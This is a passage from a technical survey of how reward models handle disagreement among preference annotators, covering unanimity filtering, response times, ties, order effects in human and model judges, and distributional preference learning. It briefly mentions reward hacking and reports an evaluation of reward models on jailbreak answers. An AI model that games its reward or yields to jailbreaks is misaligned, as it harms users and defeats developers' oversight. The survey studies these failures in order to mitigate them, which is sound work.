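Two labels from the same person are enough. Let P be the overall probability of choosing A, and let J be the probability that one annotator would choose A on two separate occasions. If everyone has the same gap, J equals P². If J is larger, some people lean towards A more than others, and

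V = (J − P²) / σ'(m)²

where σ' is the slope of the curve. The annotators don't have to label any pair twice. The researchers train a model on pairs of labels that the same person gave to different comparisons, then use it to predict J.

A simulation tested this with three equally common groups, whose favourite responses lay at different points on a circle. DPO favoured responses near the middle group's favourite, although average reward was highest near the outer two groups' favourites. The corrected version favoured responses near those two.

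The correction relies on an approximation that works best when differences between people are modest. For the students with Bradley–Terry noise, m is 1.2 and V is about 19.4, so the formula gives a probability of about −0.16 for choosing the grant information, but the true probability is 0.415. The researchers' code replaces values that are too low with a small positive number to keep the logarithm finite. The method is least reliable when a minority has a very strong need.

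If someone from every type labels every pair, a developer can recover the policy that is best for average reward. Suppose there are k equally common types and each follows its own Bradley–Terry model. The odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B are the product of the types' individual odds, which is e raised to k times the average reward gap between A and B. The developer can therefore keep only the unanimous pairs and fit DPO to them, with the predicted gap multiplied by k. The result converges to the best policy as the data grow.

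The method discards every pair on which annotators disagree, which can waste most of the data. If annotators from ten types are each equally likely to choose either response, all ten agree only once in 512 times. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give those responses must ignore every pair with a disagreement if it is to converge to the right policy. The method also relies on annotators making mistakes, since two camps with opposite preferences agree only when an annotator from one of them chooses against their own preference.

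In a test with Llama-3-8B, the researchers relabelled Anthropic's comparisons to simulate three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of the test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get the unanimous labels, the researchers redrew the three simulated votes for each pair until all three matched, so every pair stayed in the training set. In a real project these extra votes would cost money, which the comparison doesn't account for.

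Shirali and colleagues suggest a less direct method. They train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and use the average to relabel the data before running DPO. This uses the disagreements, but the developer has to train and store several models, and must either know the types or have enough linked labels to work them out.

### Response times

An annotator's response time can reveal something about how strongly they feel, and recording it doesn't require identifying them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology and neuroscience of how people choose between two options. In this model, evidence starts at zero and changes with random fluctuations. Its average rate of change is v, the annotator's utility for the first option minus their utility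 for the second. The annotator chooses the first option when the total reaches a threshold b, and the second when it reaches −b.

The chance of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), so without decision times the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. But a stronger preference also tends to produce a faster decision. In World 1 of the impossibility proof, the people who prefer b have the strong preference, so the fastest choices would mostly be for b, whereas in World 2 they would mostly be for a.

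The estimator weights each choice by its speed, counts it as positive for one option and negative for the other, and averages the results. With a threshold of 1, a choice made after 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4, one made after 0.5 units has a weight of 1, and one made after 2 units counts for almost nothing. Echenique and colleagues proved that the expected value of this average is exactly the population's mean utility difference, whatever the mix of preferences, even if each person gives only one label. They estimate the threshold from the same data, mainly from how rare very fast responses are. If the model holds and each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, the distortion falls to 1, the best possible value.

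In simulations, the error of a choice-only fit levelled off as the data grew, while the error of the new response-time estimator kept falling. The researchers also used an existing dataset in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They tried to recover the average weights that people put on money and delay from a sample of anonymous choices, and measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. The choice-only fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, and the response-time estimator reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, so the practical gain in this test was small. The task had only two features, and the researchers calculated the target weights by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices.

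When people compare two chatbot answers rather than two sums of money, they spend much of the time reading, and how long that takes depends on the length of the text and their reading speed. The model can include a period before the decision starts, but someone has to separate that period from the deliberation. The method also assumes that all annotators share one threshold, and it relies on this assumption to put different people's utilities on the same scale. An annotator who rushes because the job pays by the item has a lower threshold, and would look like someone with strong opinions. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time, and discuss ways to relax the assumption. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, so the method has not yet been tested on the kind of data it is meant for.

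### Ties and repeated questions

A simpler change is to let annotators decline to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses what this option adds. It assumes that an annotator's real response to a pair can be A, B or "neither", which covers ties, refusals and pairs that seem impossible to compare. In this model, an annotator whose response is "neither" flips a fair coin if the form allows only A or B.

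Three quantities describe each pair of responses. The first, μ, is the share of votes for A minus the share for B. The second, τ, measures persistent disagreement as the variance of annotators' long-run average choices, where A counts as +1, B as −1 and "neither" as 0. The third, α, is the share of annotators' answers that are really "neither".

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. They are compatible with any α up to 1 − |μ| and any τ up to 1 − α − μ². For example, if A wins 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4, but different groups of annotators could produce that result. There could be 70% who always pick A and 30% who always pick B, which makes τ 0.84. Every annotator could pick A 70% of the time, which makes τ zero. Or 40% could prefer A while the other 60% flip coins.

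Two additions to the data settle the matter. A "neither" button measures α directly. Asking the same people twice measures τ, because the rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals τ/2. For the 50/50 split at the start, the results would be:

| Population | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with their earlier answer | "Neither", if allowed |
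|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy judges | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeated questions alone can't distinguish noise from indifference, and the button alone can't distinguish noise from a split between two groups. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data, where a program had to decide whether to treat each disagreement as noise, personalize the response or ask for more information. The program did little better than guessing with ordinary labels, and it could reliably recognize all three cases only when it had both the repeated questions and the button.

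Measuring these quantities for a single pair takes many labels. The researchers' guarantee of classifying one pair correctly with 95% confidence, when τ and α are each at least 0.1 from the cut-off, requires about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated ones and 960 with the extra button. These bounds are cautious, and in the simulation 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 of each other kind were enough, but preference datasets rarely have even that many labels for one pair. Averaging over thousands of pairs takes far less labelling and would at least show how much of a dataset's disagreement is persistent.

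The repeat test also assumes that, for a given person, the second answer is independent of the first. If annotators remembered their first choice and repeated it to look consistent, random noise would look like a stable preference, so the repeats need to be well separated.

Collecting ties helps little if the training procedure can't use them. *TODO* (2024) notes that the standard DPO loss cannot handle tied labels, since it requires one preferred and one rejected response. Developers could count a tie as half a win for each response, but that would produce the same average as an even split among annotators, so the two cases would again be indistinguishable.

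### Labels that express no stable preference

All these remedies depend on annotators having preferences to recover, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute. They cite sixty years of behavioural research, starting with a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for such answers, given by people who have no real opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Other studies found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. For example, people make different choices when the same medical outcome is described as a 90% survival rate than when it is described as a 10% mortality rate.

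Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets in which people rated prompts or responses from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20% of them. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, 36% of 673 cases differed by that much, although the prompts were less alike. One annotator rated the harm of a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls at 100, and that of a reworded version of much the same request at 0. Across the three pairs of prompts the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

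They then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which a person gave clearly different ratings to identical exchanges. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, such as the wildly varying scores for a stock greeting mentioned earlier, and 14 to be constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

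The instability is real, but the classification of the inconsistencies is weaker evidence. It covers only 44 cases, which the researchers chose because the ratings differed, so the proportions don't apply to labels in general. The researchers also separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences partly by asking whether the content gave anyone a reason to care, so it is unsurprising that they classified all the inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes.

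Another difficulty is that these are ratings, while reward models usually learn from comparisons. Someone who rates two responses 80 and 60 on Monday and 60 and 40 on Thursday has changed both ratings but still prefers the first response. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be a more direct task, and that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. Their argument is strongest for judgments about values, such as political neutrality or harm.

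A defender of the standard approach could reply that inconsistent answers are still informative. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues largely agree when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object to treating answers this way when no preference lies behind them, or when the answers vary with the wording of the question. Siththaranjan and colleagues' notation can cover these cases too, by including the wording or the annotator's mood in the hidden context. But an average over moods and wordings is a doubtful thing to optimize, even if it could be measured perfectly.

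To find out which labels to trust, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

- repeat some items in later sessions
- reword some items without changing their meaning
- vary the order in which the options appear
- compare each annotator's answers to different questions about the same value

They would exclude or give less weight to answers that look like non-attitudes, redesign questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the task or screen annotators when errors come from the labelling process. They would then train on the answers that pass these checks, using methods that allow for different values where people still disagree.

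Choosing dependable people in advance is unlikely to replace these checks. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. The researchers report that the problem persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so carelessness does not fully explain it. They suggest repeating a small subset of items to keep the cost down, but do not specify how large it has to be. An option to express no opinion would catch some of the remaining cases, and adding one to a survey can change the results dramatically. But annotators have to notice that they have no opinion, and someone who makes up a preference on the spot may sincerely believe they had it all along.

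## Position effects and the influence of the other options shown

An annotator with a stable preference may still choose differently when two responses swap positions on the screen. Standard preference learning can't represent this position effect, because its scores give response A the same chance of beating response B in either order. The order is part of the hidden context unless the dataset records it and the model uses it.

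### Adding an order term

Sports statisticians face the same problem with home advantage. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a correction that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977. It multiplies the odds of the home team, or of the food that a taster tries first, by a constant. On the log-odds scale this adds a term, written here as h:

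log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + h if A comes first

log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) − h if A comes second

A positive h favours the response shown first. At h = 1, that response wins 73% of the time against an equally good one. A negative h favours the response shown second. The model is fitted like an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with the added condition that the predicted number of wins for the first position must equal the actual number.

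Suppose the better of two responses has a true lead of 0.5, and the first position adds 1. A developer who ignores the order would then see the following:

| Display | Choices of the better response | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| No position effect, for comparison | 62% | 0.5 |
| Better response always first | 82% | 1.5 |
| Better response always second | 38% | −0.5 |
| Each order half the time | 60% | 0.4 |

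Balancing the orders preserves the direction of the preference but shrinks the gap, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens towards its ends. Coming first raises the better response's share by 20 points, from 62% to 82%, while coming second lowers it by 24 points, so the average is below 62%. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *DIAL* that the gap shrinks for every nonzero gap and every nonzero order effect. The balance doesn't have to be exact to preserve the direction. In this example, the pooled choices favour the worse response only if the better one comes first less than 28% of the time.

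The size of the gap still matters in policy training, which multiplies the odds of the better response by e^(gap/β). At β = 0.1, the true gap multiplies them by about 150, the shrunken gap by about 50, and the inflated gap of 1.5 by more than 3 million.

Balancing the orders shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, so a developer can't undo the effect by scaling all the gaps up by the same factor. At h = 1, it reduces very small gaps by about 21% and a gap of 5 by 9%. When three responses are all compared with each other, the averaged choices therefore don't usually fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores exactly. Cai and colleagues add that the misfit can be small, and that over the range of gaps in a real dataset the averaging may act almost like a simple rescaling.

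Most reward models score one response at a time without receiving its position, so they can't learn that raters favor one position. Position can still affect their scores when certain kinds of response tend to appear in the same place. For example, if raters favor the first response and one language model's answers always come first, a reward model may learn to give higher scores to that model's style.

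### Which data separate order from quality

If annotators always see A first and choose it 82% of the time, there are many possible explanations. A's score may be 1.5 higher than the other option's with no position effect, 0.5 higher with a bonus of 1 for being shown first, or 0.5 lower with a bonus of 2. Collecting more labels in the same order wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

Showing the pair in both orders separates the true gap between the responses from the order effect. In the example, the log-odds of choosing the better response are 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. Half their sum is the true gap, 0.5, and half their difference is the order effect, 1. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge*, and their proof also allows for ties.

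If the order effect is the same for every pair, a developer doesn't have to show every pair in both orders. Cai and colleagues proved that showing one pair in both orders is enough in principle, as long as the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through others. A common design doesn't meet this requirement because it compares a new model only with an old one and always puts the new model's answers first. The new model then gets the same advantage from its position in every comparison, which can't be distinguished from higher quality in all its answers.

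Some designs can identify the order effect without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose annotators compare a with b, b with c, and a with c, and always see the options in alphabetical order. The log-odds of the first two comparisons add up to the gap between a and c plus two order bonuses. The log-odds of the direct comparison contain the same gap plus only one bonus, so subtracting them from the sum gives the order bonus, h.

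This shortcut relies on the score gaps adding up, which they often don't when annotators have different preferences. In the earlier three-option example, 55% of annotators preferred a to b, 95% preferred b to c, and 55% preferred a to c, with no position effect. If those annotators had seen every pair in alphabetical order, a model with an order term would fit all three shares perfectly with a first-position bonus of 2.94, equal scores for b and c, and a score for a that is 2.74 lower. The model would estimate a large position effect where there was none and rank the option with the highest expected utility last. Also showing each pair in the reverse order would reveal the mistake, because the shares would be the same in both orders.

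### Evidence from people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report a small preference for Response 2 over Response 1 in a large annotation project. Usually, three to five annotators labelled each task. They rated two responses separately on several five-point scales, then said which was better and by how much. After the researchers combined the three most similar judgments for each task, Response 2 was ahead in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The difference was especially marked among slight preferences (18.5% against 14.8%).

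The researchers suggest that the response people read later may have made a stronger impression. Another possible explanation is that stronger language models wrote Response 2 more often. The separate helpfulness ratings show a similar asymmetry, with Response 2 rated higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. This is consistent with Response 2 being better on average, but reading order could also have affected the ratings, because the same annotators gave both kinds of judgment. Randomizing and recording the order would have made it possible to distinguish the two explanations.

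Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, showed judges each pair of responses in both orders. They counted how often a judge picked the first response both times and how often the judge picked the last both times. Random choice would produce each result about 25% of the time. For crowdworkers judging 750 pairs of responses, the higher of the two rates was 20%.

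People may still have a position effect. In the model with an order term h, if the two choices are independent, picking the first response both times is e^(2h) times as common as picking the last both times, whatever the gap in quality. The ratio of the two rates therefore gives h. GPT-4 picked the first response both times in 17% of pairs and the last both times in 6%. Both rates are below 25%, but their ratio implies an h of about 0.5 in favour of the first position. The published human result gives only one of the two rates, so it can't show whether people favoured either position.

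The strongest evidence about people comes from a change on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Before August 2009, the sites listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that in random order. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) compared votes under the two rules on Stack Overflow, the network's largest site. They used about 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it, and looked at cases where exactly two answers were tied and the asker had not yet accepted one.

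The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it was listed first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older one won about 45% of the time when listed first and 35% in random order, which implies about 25% when listed second. In the notation above, h is roughly 0.45 and the gap is about 0.65 in favour of the newer answer. An earlier study of the same change found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled pages with different numbers of answers.

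Burghardt and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which crowdworkers chose the most correct answer to questions from a forum for English learners. When the answers were in random order, workers favoured those near the top if there were eight, but the last one if there were only two. The researchers could not explain the preference for the last answer. When the page also showed made-up vote counts and sorted the answers by them, workers favoured the top whether there were eight answers or two, although the counts had no detectable influence once position was taken into account. Workers also moved their mouse over the lower answers less often when the counts were visible, which suggests that they paid less attention to those answers.

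A developer therefore can't reuse a correction from another project, since even its sign can change with the layout. But the two-answer result is in the same direction as the asymmetry in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators also compared two responses.

### Evidence from model judges

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, and some of these have far larger position effects than the ones above. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues asked three models to compare pairs of summaries from SummEval, a dataset of human-rated summaries, in both orders. The prompt told each model to answer with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie. The table gives the published estimates as values of h, which are twice the figures in the paper because of a difference in notation. The last column gives the value implied by the ratio of the two counts:

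| Judge | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Published estimate of h | h from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.14 | −1.16 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | −4.70 | −3.34 |

The two methods agree closely for the first two judges. The exact figure for Claude-Haiku-4.5 means little because the ratio depends on a single case. Without that case, the simple calculation would give an infinite order effect, just as an option that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score. Bayesian methods avoid this by using a prior distribution that makes extreme values unlikely, as Issa Mattos and Martins Silva Ramos (2021) explain in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*.

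By either estimate, Claude-Haiku-4.5 mostly picked the summary shown second when given this prompt. At h = −4.7, the first summary would need a lead of 4.7 to have an even chance of being picked, whereas the same lead would win 99% of the time if there were no position effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had little or no position effect, since the range of plausible values around its estimate includes zero. These results come from three small or inexpensive models and one summarization dataset, and they might differ with a prompt that allows reasoning before the verdict.

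The researchers argue that combining several judges can help because their opposing position effects cancel out. In this experiment, however, all three estimates favour the second summary, so an average of the three judges would still favour it. Older tests by Koo and colleagues show that models can lean in either direction. ChatGPT picked the first answer in both orders 38% of the time and the last 3% of the time, while Baize, a small open model, picked the last in 95% of pairs. A panel could contain judges whose effects cancel, but a developer would have to measure each judge to find out.

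### Correcting the judges, and what it costs

*DIAL* combines many model judges with a small number of human comparisons. Cai and colleagues use it to rank language models by the quality of their answers, so each score belongs to a model, not to a single response. The method has three parts:

1. It gives each judge its own scores and its own order term, and fits them to that judge's comparisons.
2. It splits the judges' scores, without the order terms, into a ranking direction they share and the patterns on which they differ.
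3. It uses human comparisons to decide how strongly the shared direction should count. With 20 models, this means estimating one number from the human data instead of 19 separate gaps.

The third part works well only if people roughly share the judges' consensus. An adaptive version therefore lets the human comparisons change the consensus too. It chooses how to weight the two kinds of data by estimating how well the fit under each weighting would predict a held-out human comparison.

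The researchers collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 model judges on three public datasets, showing every comparison in both orders. They then took five judges that are sensitive to order and tested a mix in which 95% of the judgments came from one order and 5% from the other. On this mix, a fit that ignored both order and the judges' identities became much worse at predicting human choices. Adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position made it worse still, and also harmed a version of *DIAL* without order terms. The versions with order terms remained stable.

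Using a single order term for each judge is a simplification because position may matter more when two answers are closely matched or long. In a simulation with 800 human comparisons, the strength of the effect varied from pair to pair. As this variation grew, the adaptive method's rank correlation with the true human ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.93, but it stayed above the 0.89 achieved by human comparisons alone. The simulated people agreed perfectly with the judges' consensus, which helped the method.

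*DIAL* also assumes that the human comparisons contain no position effect. If people see the answers in a balanced order, the resulting error should be modest, because a position effect would mainly shrink the gaps between answers in the human data. If the order is unbalanced, the method may correct the judges for position effects and then calibrate them to human choices that still contain one.

Showing every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, so a fixed budget covers half as many pairs, and human annotators may answer from memory the second time. Randomizing and recording the order takes almost no extra work, and the *DIAL* experiment suggests that swapping a small fraction of the pairs can be enough to estimate the order effect. That estimate is reliable only if the effect is fairly constant across pairs. A developer who wants to know whether a particular verdict depends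 on the order still has to show that pair in both orders.

The developer must also decide what to do when the two verdicts conflict, and an obvious choice is to discard the pair. In the worked example, if the two choices are independent, this leaves 42% of the pairs, and the better response wins 73% of those. The apparent gap is then exactly 1, twice the true gap. The order effect cancels because it raises the odds in one order by the same factor as it lowers them in the other, but the quality gap is counted twice. The same arithmetic applies to unanimous labels from two annotators, and halving the fitted gap corrects the error. Without this correction, developers train on preferences that look too strong. Discarding conflicting pairs also removes mostly close pairs, where another opinion would have been most useful.

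### When a third option changes the choice

The other options shown can also change how people compare two things, even if the order is random. Consumer research describes three common patterns. In the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when a clearly worse version of it is also shown. In the compromise effect, they choose an option more often when it falls between more extreme ones. In the similarity effect, they choose an option less often when a close substitute is also shown.

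Suppose a shop sells Basic headphones for $50, with a sound rating of 60, and Premium headphones for $100, with a rating of 80. The shares below are invented to show what each effect would look like when the shop adds a third product:

| Third product | Basic | Premium | Third | Premium's lead over Basic (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – | 0 |
| $110, rating 75 (attraction) | 42% | 55% | 3% | 0.27 |
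| $180, rating 90 (compromise) | 35% | 45% | 20% | 0.25 |
| $100, rating 80, another colour (similarity) | 50% | 25% | 25% | −0.69 |

The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets makes each option's share proportional to e raised to its score. The ratio between two options' shares then depends only on those two options' scores, so the last column would be zero in every row. A new product would take customers from the old ones in proportion to their existing shares.

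Differences between customers can explain the last row. If half of them want low prices and half want good sound, the second colour splits the second group and doesn't affect the first. But no mixture of customers with fixed utilities can produce the attraction row, where Premium's share rises from 50% to 55%. Adding an option could make such customers switch from Premium to the new product, but never from Basic to Premium. The hidden-context notation used so far can't represent this effect either, because the utility u(a, z) depends on the option and the context but not on the other options shown.

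One solution is to let an option's utility depend on the whole set. Each option gets a base utility, an adjustment for each rival present, and further adjustments for combinations of rivals. In the attraction row, the $110 headphones would raise Premium's utility by 0.27 more than they raise Basic's. DeepHalo, a neural choice model from 2026, uses set-dependent utilities. This flexibility requires more data. With ten options, a complete description needs 512 terms per option, one for every possible combination of the other nine. Keeping only the base utility and the adjustments for single rivals reduces this to ten, but misses any effect that appears only when two particular rivals are both present.

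The size of these effects is less certain when people rank chatbot responses. Shoppers can see a price and a rating at a glance, but the qualities of a response take time to judge. Length might be a drawback in the way a high price is, since a long answer takes more time to read. Showing a long, muddled answer could then make a long, clear one look better compared with a short one, but this is a conjecture.

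The experiment by Burghardt and colleagues offers some indirect evidence, because workers saw the same two answers either alone or with six others. The researchers averaged over positions and compared how popular the two answers were in the two settings. The rank correlation was 0.58 without vote counts and 0.74 with them. The answers' relative popularity was therefore largely but not completely the same, and random variation in the votes could account for some of the difference. The experiment did not add a deliberately inferior version of one answer, so it can't show whether the attraction effect occurs.

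Pairwise datasets can't show whether a third response changes the choice between two others, because annotators never see a third response. A model in which each response's score depends on the other options shown could explain pairwise choices that don't fit a single set of scores, but so could a mixture of annotators with different preferences. Rankings of several responses, such as those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, are more informative. A developer could show some annotators A, B and a worse version of B, show others A, B and an unrelated response, and randomize the order for everyone. If B beat A more often in the first group, the pairwise labels extracted from such rankings would depend on which other responses were in the batch.

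## Learning a distribution of utilities instead of one score

A standard reward model can give the same middling score to a response that everyone finds acceptable and to one that half the annotators love and half dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to tell such responses apart. A DPL model takes the same prompts and responses as a standard model and trains on the same anonymous comparisons, but it outputs a probability distribution over utilities for each response. The width of the distribution should show how much the response's utility varies with the hidden context, such as the annotator or the labelling criterion.

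### How a spread comes out of wins and losses

The mean-and-variance version returns two numbers for each response, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a bell curve. It treats a comparison as two independent draws, one from each response's curve, and the higher draw wins. This gives

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The loss is −log of the predicted probability of the annotator's actual choice. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If σ_A rises to 3, A wins only 62% of the time, so a wide spread pulls the prediction towards an even split.

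The categorical version divides utility into evenly spaced levels (ten, from 0 to 1, in the published experiments) and returns a probability for each level. The chance of a win is a sum over all pairs of levels:

P(A over B) = sum over i, j of p_A(i) × p_B(j) × w(i, j)

Here w is 1 if level i is higher than level j, ½ if they are the same and 0 if it is lower. The loss is again −log of the probability of the recorded choice. If people split evenly into two opposed camps over a response, this version can put half of the response's probability on the top level and half on the bottom. The mean-and-variance version uses a bell curve, which has a single peak, so it can only represent the split as a broad hump around the middle.

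A comparison records only which response won, so evidence about the spread of a response's utility comes from its results against different rivals. In the synthetic test described earlier, option a had utility a if a was below 0.8, and otherwise had utility 2a or 0 with equal probability. Option 0.9 therefore wins half its comparisons with option 0.7 and half with option 0.1, although 0.7 always beats 0.1. No single score for 0.9 can produce these results, but a distribution with half its weight above both rivals' utilities and half below them can. DPL did learn wide distributions for the options above 0.8.

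Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the spread across a whole dataset with a version of r-squared, the measure of explained variance used in regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within each distribution)

An r² of 1 would mean that the prompt and response explain all the variation in utility, and 1 − r² is the share due to hidden context. In the synthetic test, every option a has an average utility of a, so the variance of the means is 1/12, or about 0.083. The coin adds an average variance of about 0.163. The true r² is therefore about 0.34, which means the coin accounts for about two-thirds of the variation while affecting only a fifth of the options.

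### Disagreement and scarce data

When two groups of people disagree about a response, more labels won't resolve the disagreement, so a DPL distribution should stay wide. Uncertainty caused by scarce data, however, shrinks as labels accumulate. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) pairs each kind of uncertainty with a different method. A learned variance captures ambiguity in the human data, while a Bayesian reward model, which keeps a distribution over its weights, captures what the model has not yet learned. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a framework for the second kind of uncertainty, in which reward models add upper and lower confidence bounds to their scores.

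A narrow DPL distribution offers little reassurance about an unfamiliar kind of prompt, since the network may be extrapolating from data that never covered it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures uncertainty from scarce data by the disagreement among an ensemble of value estimates, and uncertainty from inconsistent annotations by the variability between annotators. It then gives less weight to rewards that look unreliable.

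### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried DPL on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Their first attempt failed to hide the criterion, because a model could infer it from the prompt. Most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most helpfulness prompts were innocent. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original worker, it agreed with the worker 63% of the time, which is close to how often Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its workers.

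They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on each kind of label alone and on the mixture. The r² values were:

| Training labels | Mean-and-variance DPL | Categorical DPL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave their lowest r² for the mixed data, as they should. The absolute values are harder to use, because one version gave 0.53 for the mixed data and the other gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone. A developer with one dataset and one r² therefore could not tell whether the dataset mixed two criteria.

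Part of the gap between the columns probably comes from choices in the categorical design. The levels are evenly spaced by convention. The loss depends only on which level is higher, so the labels can't be used to test this spacing, but it affects r². The researchers also added a small entropy bonus to stabilize training, which rewards wider distributions regardless of the annotators' preferences. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing datasets under the same version and settings.

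### Scoring by a low quantile

A distribution also allows cautious scoring. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by its 0.01 quantile, the value its utility falls below in only 1% of draws. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. One of their test prompts asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. DPL gave the compliant answer a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, because annotators judging helpfulness tend to prefer such answers and annotators judging harmlessness tend to prefer refusals. Suppose the means were 1.5 for the compliant answer and 1 for the refusal, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.5. The 0.01 quantiles would be about −1.3 and −0.2, so the refusal would score higher.

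The full test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The answers came from the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and in each pair one model had answered safely and the other had not. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness test data in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the workers chose.

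| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
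| Categorical DPL, by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not reduce the jailbreak rate by itself. Scored by their means, both DPL models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did, and all of the improvement came from the quantile. It was also uneven. The standard model preferred the harmful answer in 47 of the 187 pairs, mean-and-variance DPL in 38 by its quantile, and categorical DPL in 25. A difference of nine pairs could easily be chance, while one of 22 is harder to dismiss. Both quantile scores cost about two points of helpfulness accuracy compared with the standard model. (Pareto-optimal preference learning, which keeps a whole set of reward functions, later reached 17.6% on the same test without any cautious scoring.)

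These are results about reward models from 2023. Siththaranjan and colleagues expected a policy trained on such a reward to inherit its preferences, but they did not train one in the experiment. A developer who knows which criterion each label used can also train two reward models and combine them openly, so DPL is most useful when nobody recorded the criterion.

Scoring by a low quantile can also penalize helpful responses, which the jailbreak test was not designed to show. A low quantile penalizes disagreement whatever its cause, and a bell curve treats the disagreement as symmetric. With the utilities used earlier for the college-admissions chatbot, the grant information has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, so even a model that had learned both numbers perfectly would score it at 2 − 2.33 × 4, or about −7.3. The essay tips would score about −0.1. Yet the lowest utility is 0 for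 both responses, so no student is worse off with the grant information than low-income students are with the tips. The grant information would be penalized as if it risked serious harm, when the disagreement comes from a minority's strong need for it.

### What independent draws get wrong

Both versions of DPL assume that the two utilities in a comparison vary independently. But a real comparison involves one annotator, whose circumstances affect both. Suppose one half of the annotators value response a at 1 and response b at 0, while the other half value a at 11 and b at 10. Everyone prefers a. If a model had learned exactly these utilities and drew from them independently, it would sometimes set one camp's value for a against the other camp's value for b:

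- a at 1 against b at 0: a wins
- a at 1 against b at 10: b wins
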